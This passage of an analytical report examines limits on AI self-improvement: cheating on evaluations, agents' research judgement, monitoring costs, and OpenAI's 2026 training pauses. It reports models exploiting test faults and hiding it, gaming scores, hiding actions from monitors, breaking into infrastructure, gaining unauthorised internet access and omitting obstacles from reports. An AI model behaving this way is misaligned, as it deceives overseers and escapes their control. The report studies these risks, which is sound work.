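Tests come second in the ranking, but a capable model can make even a careful test almost useless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model exploited faults in the test software, found answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

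The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress.

Each way of counting cheating attempts has a serious flaw. Counting them as failures makes the score too low whenever the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that leaving out the attempts removed some of the most informative tasks. Research & Development World reports that the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that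 METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

A person reading METR's results can allow for the cheating, but an automated loop could reward it, as happened on a small scale in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Cheating also makes it hard to tell whether a loop is recursive, because that requires a fair comparison between the old improver and the new one.

AI systems can sometimes detect when their own tests are bad. While A-Evolve-Training was refining its 30-billion-parameter model, some candidates set record scores on the system's own development test without doing better on an outside measure. The system detected this and started to treat a high score on its own test as evidence against a candidate. It could do this only because it had the outside measure.

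Evaluation is therefore partly a skill that training can improve. Several research groups now train evaluators alongside the models they judge, so that the evaluators become harder to fool as the models improve. Chen and colleagues think it is still unclear whether this removes the errors that a model and its evaluator share. Finding those errors requires a check from outside the loop, and for the most open-ended research a person still usually provides it.

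### Research without a scoreboard

Anthropic says research judgement includes choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Its best evidence that models are improving at this is the test in which newer models proposed better next steps in a research session, though they rarely beat a strong human choice. The test covers single steps in projects whose goals people had already chosen, so it gives little evidence about whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem. Choosing problems well is becoming more important at Anthropic, where staff working with Claude now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

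Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents' judgement over a whole research project. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about how language models take on personas, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips to write a paper on each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

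The agents could do the engineering. They fixed faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The research team had to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but the agents solved the other technical problems themselves. Nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed in advance had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

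The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had tried first, but dropped them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When their ideas failed, both agents narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and they finished having spent less than half of their model budget.

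The agents had plenty of warning that the papers were weak, because an AI reviewer inside the system read draft after draft and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human reviewers but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the agents' main weakness was deciding how to respond to criticism.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding harness and saw most of the same failures. This agent used real data in its tests, which the other agents had mostly failed to do, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days. It ran many small tests and had little money left by the time it found something worth testing properly.

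The study has other weaknesses besides its small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These are good reasons not to generalise about how often agents fail, but they probably don't explain scores this low. The study also doesn't show that the agents' weakness is permanent. Earlier trials with the model's reasoning turned off produced much worse papers, and the team plans to test newer models.

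### When the same model succeeds

An Anthropic study using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, got a much better result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one for about half an hour on one chip and shared what they found.

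The agents' score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% therefore got 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, which penalises a method that works on only some of the tests. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

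The best methods improved all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. About three-quarters of the methods trained a model on its own output, and the rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model. This is further evidence that a model can improve by training on its own output when an outside test selects the method.

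Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected human researchers' ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat those ideas on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. The 28 researchers had published on these problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. But they could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for the value of many quick trials than for better judgement by the agents.

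Another of the team's experiments is stronger evidence about judgement. They gave 30 groups of agents a human researcher's idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, so human guidance on which method to try did not seem to help with this kind of problem. However, people had already decided which behaviours to correct and how to measure success, and those decisions are a large part of research judgement.

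The agents also cheated less successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's test. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The team had hidden one test completely, kept the scoring separate and had a second AI system inspect the code before each run. These precautions seem to have worked, but the monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the model would not classify as wrong.

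The two studies used different harnesses, but the most important difference is probably the feedback. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents got a meaningful score after every short trial. The agents that wrote papers had to work out for themselves what would count as success, and had only a few days to do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect their method to slow down on problems that appear only after days of work, because each trial would take much longer.

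They also tried something closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an automated test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The data set that produced the 65% score had only about 2,400 examples. A weaker model can therefore help train a stronger one, although the score covers only the behaviours Sonnet was trying to improve.

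*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when good work is hard to recognise, automated research may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The results would look convincing, and a laboratory could build on them for several rounds before anyone found the errors.

### Whether training can improve judgement

Anthropic suggests that models may come to acquire research judgement, as they have other abilities they once lacked. That seems most likely for judging others' proposals, because developers can collect proposals and expert verdicts to train on. Today's models are still poor at this. Chen and colleagues describe a test built from 1,099 research proposals, in which all 12 leading models tended to rate proposals as sounder than expert reviewers had.

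AI reviewers could provide a training signal if they could tell good papers from bad ones. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' drafts, but every draft was bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether reviewers can tell the difference also requires papers that deserve to be accepted.

Paying people to review the work might be affordable. Suppose a company ran 10,000 projects of the size Kirgis and colleagues used, with $3,000 of model use each, and paid experts $150 an hour to spend two days reviewing each paper. The model use would cost $30 million and the reviews $24 million, and the experiments would cost extra. Both sums are small compared with Anthropic's computing bill. It would be harder to find enough experts, and enough good questions that nobody had already answered in public.

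Choosing research questions is harder to teach. An expert can tell within days whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but it may take years to find out whether the question was worth asking. Chen and colleagues point out that even a perfect evaluator of answers would not reveal that a research programme was no longer worthwhile. People find this difficult too, so AI systems could match human researchers without being especially good at it. No known result shows that this is a fixed barrier, but the evidence of progress is weaker here than for any of the other limits.

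## Do safety failures and deliberate restraint slow it?

Safety failures interrupted training at OpenAI twice in 2026 and led the company to shelve a model, but there is no clear sign that they have slowed overall progress. The two pauses lasted a total of 25 days. When OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, its researchers moved most of the computing power to other models. Permanent checks could matter more than pauses because they add time or cost to every later round of development.

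### Checking at human speed

A laboratory can safely hand over only as much research as it can trust or check. Suppose checking an hour of an agent's work takes a person a fraction c of an hour. One person can then keep up with at most

1/c

agents working the same hours. If c is 10%, that's ten agents, and an eleventh only lengthens the queue. If the agents become reliable enough for c to fall to 5%, the limit rises to 20, even though each agent works no faster. A failure that makes staff check more closely lowers the limit again.

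By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If every ten days of agent effort took one day to check (c = 10%), checking all of it would take about a third of everyone's time. Researchers also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

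Anthropic has found that human code review is a bottleneck. Its engineers have eight times as much code to merge as in 2024, so those who once spent 10% of their time on review would now need 80% to read every line at the old speed. Claude therefore reviews each proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Staff also correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, so checking may now need less time.

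Automated systems can take over some of the monitoring. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of unauthorised behaviour and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. If this is in addition to the power used to run the models, the same chips can do about 83% as much work with monitoring as without it. With algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, two months of progress would make up the loss.

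Monitors can fail too. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Faults that pass to the next model

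When AI systems help train their successors, a fault that reviewers miss can outlast the model that caused it. thezvi quotes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card on this risk. A model could alter test results, write unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Its work might look normal and do no immediate harm, but compromise the research and safety measures used for later models. Reward hacking is the simplest example of such a fault.

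Hidden faults might force a laboratory to slow down, because more thorough checking takes time and a fault discovered late could force the company to discard several generations of work. Suppose, as an invented example, that each hidden fault in one model would cause two in the next if nobody checked. If checks catch 60% of the new faults, 0.8 remain for each original one, and the number of faults falls with every generation. If checks catch only 40%, 1.2 remain, and after five generations there are about 2.5 times as many faults as at the start.

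Anthropic also worries that unintended behaviour, which is now rare in its models, could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. The GPT-6.2 results give some reason for concern. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. If people have to check such reports themselves, they lose some of the time the agents save.

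### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause began after it discovered on 20 July that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure and another company's systems. It temporarily shut down the service that runs models' code during training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found evidence that one of those models, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and added restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory delaying a model specifically because of such abilities.

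| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some other research, under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Tests of whether agents could escape their restricted environments |
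| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | The release of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol |

OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But GPT-6 Astra came out two days later.

The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The pause ended 47 days before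 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, though some of that model's training may have happened before the pause.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. If OpenAI had released it in October as planned, users would have had an improved Astra 17 to 47 days earlier.

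Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its main development evidently continued, since it finished training three new models between July and October.

### Later releases or slower progress?

OpenAI's own figures show that the effect of restricting research depends heavily on how a company does it. Shutting down the service that runs models' code sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning, because many teams depended on that service. The restrictions of 7 August applied only to Astra. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class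 models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

The same computing power doesn't necessarily produce the same progress. Researchers may learn less about the next frontier model from experiments on a weaker one, and some of the work on Astra during this period was meant to test safeguards. Experiments per active researcher still reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the restrictions may still have slowed research.

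The later models don't show an obvious slowdown either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, and its cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of nine percentage points on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. thezvi finds it hard to say whether the new model is on or above the earlier trend on OpenAI's version of Epoch's capabilities index. One model released 11 weeks after its predecessor is too little evidence to determine whether progress has slowed.

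METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, based on data collected while the company was pausing some environments and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. Restraint is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect at Anthropic, but METR's estimate could not detect a small one. The estimate covers about a year. If Anthropic had stopped all work for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, its average pace over that year would have fallen by only about 7%. That would have lowered METR's estimate from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.8, a change well within the margin of error.

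The evidence so far suggests that restraint has changed when models come out and delayed some of the work behind them, without measurably changing the rate of progress. Holding back a release may hardly affect recursive self-improvement, because a company's own researchers can use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal use as a separate stage before release, with its own safety review. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra after the company shelved it.

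Three kinds of data would help show whether a pause slowed research or only delayed releases: the computing power used for all research before, during and after each pause; the original planned release dates; and test scores for internal models, dated by when training finished. OpenAI has published the computing figures only for some of its reinforcement learning. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, but nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of OpenAI's pace.

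OpenAI's permanent requirements are more likely to cause a lasting slowdown. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and reviews safety before a model moves to the next stage. It says these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". If each round of improvement needed a two-week review, a laboratory that went through four rounds a year would spend eight weeks on reviews. If AI shortened the rounds so that 12 fitted into a year, it would spend 24 weeks. Reviews would therefore take up more of the year as other work sped up, unless AI shortened them too.

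### The case for slowing down on purpose

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He thought AI's growing ability to build its successors was driving recent advances. If the pace of development doubles, a model will fall as far behind the frontier during a six-month safety study as it used to in a year.

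Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, and Sam Altman supported the idea, according to KSL. They could tell the public how fast research was going and whether a company was keeping its promises, but they would not slow research by themselves. SmarterX reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in favour of slowing down.

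The Anthropic Institute had already proposed a slowdown that companies and governments could verify. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to cover well-funded laboratories in several countries and specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark concede that this is harder than controlling missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than silos and the chips have many other uses. Whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Earlier arms-control systems took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think there will be that much time for AI.

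Based on its experience in August, OpenAI argues that discussions about pace should also cover what companies do with computing power they can't use for restricted work. An agreement that restricted only the most capable models would let companies use the same chips on other models. That might still reduce the immediate danger, but research into better training methods could continue.

### Competition and the limits of voluntary restraint

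Favaro and Clark also give the main argument against one company pausing alone. It can do so immediately, but this mostly changes who is in front, and everyone may be less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. OpenAI's rivals gained ground in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra was overtaken by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on some coding benchmarks and by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. Even after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 led that index by three points. The pauses may have contributed, but these companies often overtake one another when none has paused.

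A long pause would also have to include developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. SmarterX expects open models to take 6–12 months to match the most capable closed ones. If only the closed laboratories stopped for a year, they could lose their whole lead, although open developers might also slow down without new frontier models to learn from.

Delay also holds back safety research. OpenAI wants automated researchers partly to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and on defences against dangerous agents. Its agents have found weaknesses in its own research environments, which suggests that they could help with this work. But they can help only if people can trust their reports, and GPT-6.2 has left information out of its reports, so people can't yet take that trust for granted.

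Governments could make restraint easier for companies by imposing the same limits on all competitors. The US government has shown little interest in doing so. President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. OpenAI itself decided when its two pauses began, what they covered and when it was safe to resume.
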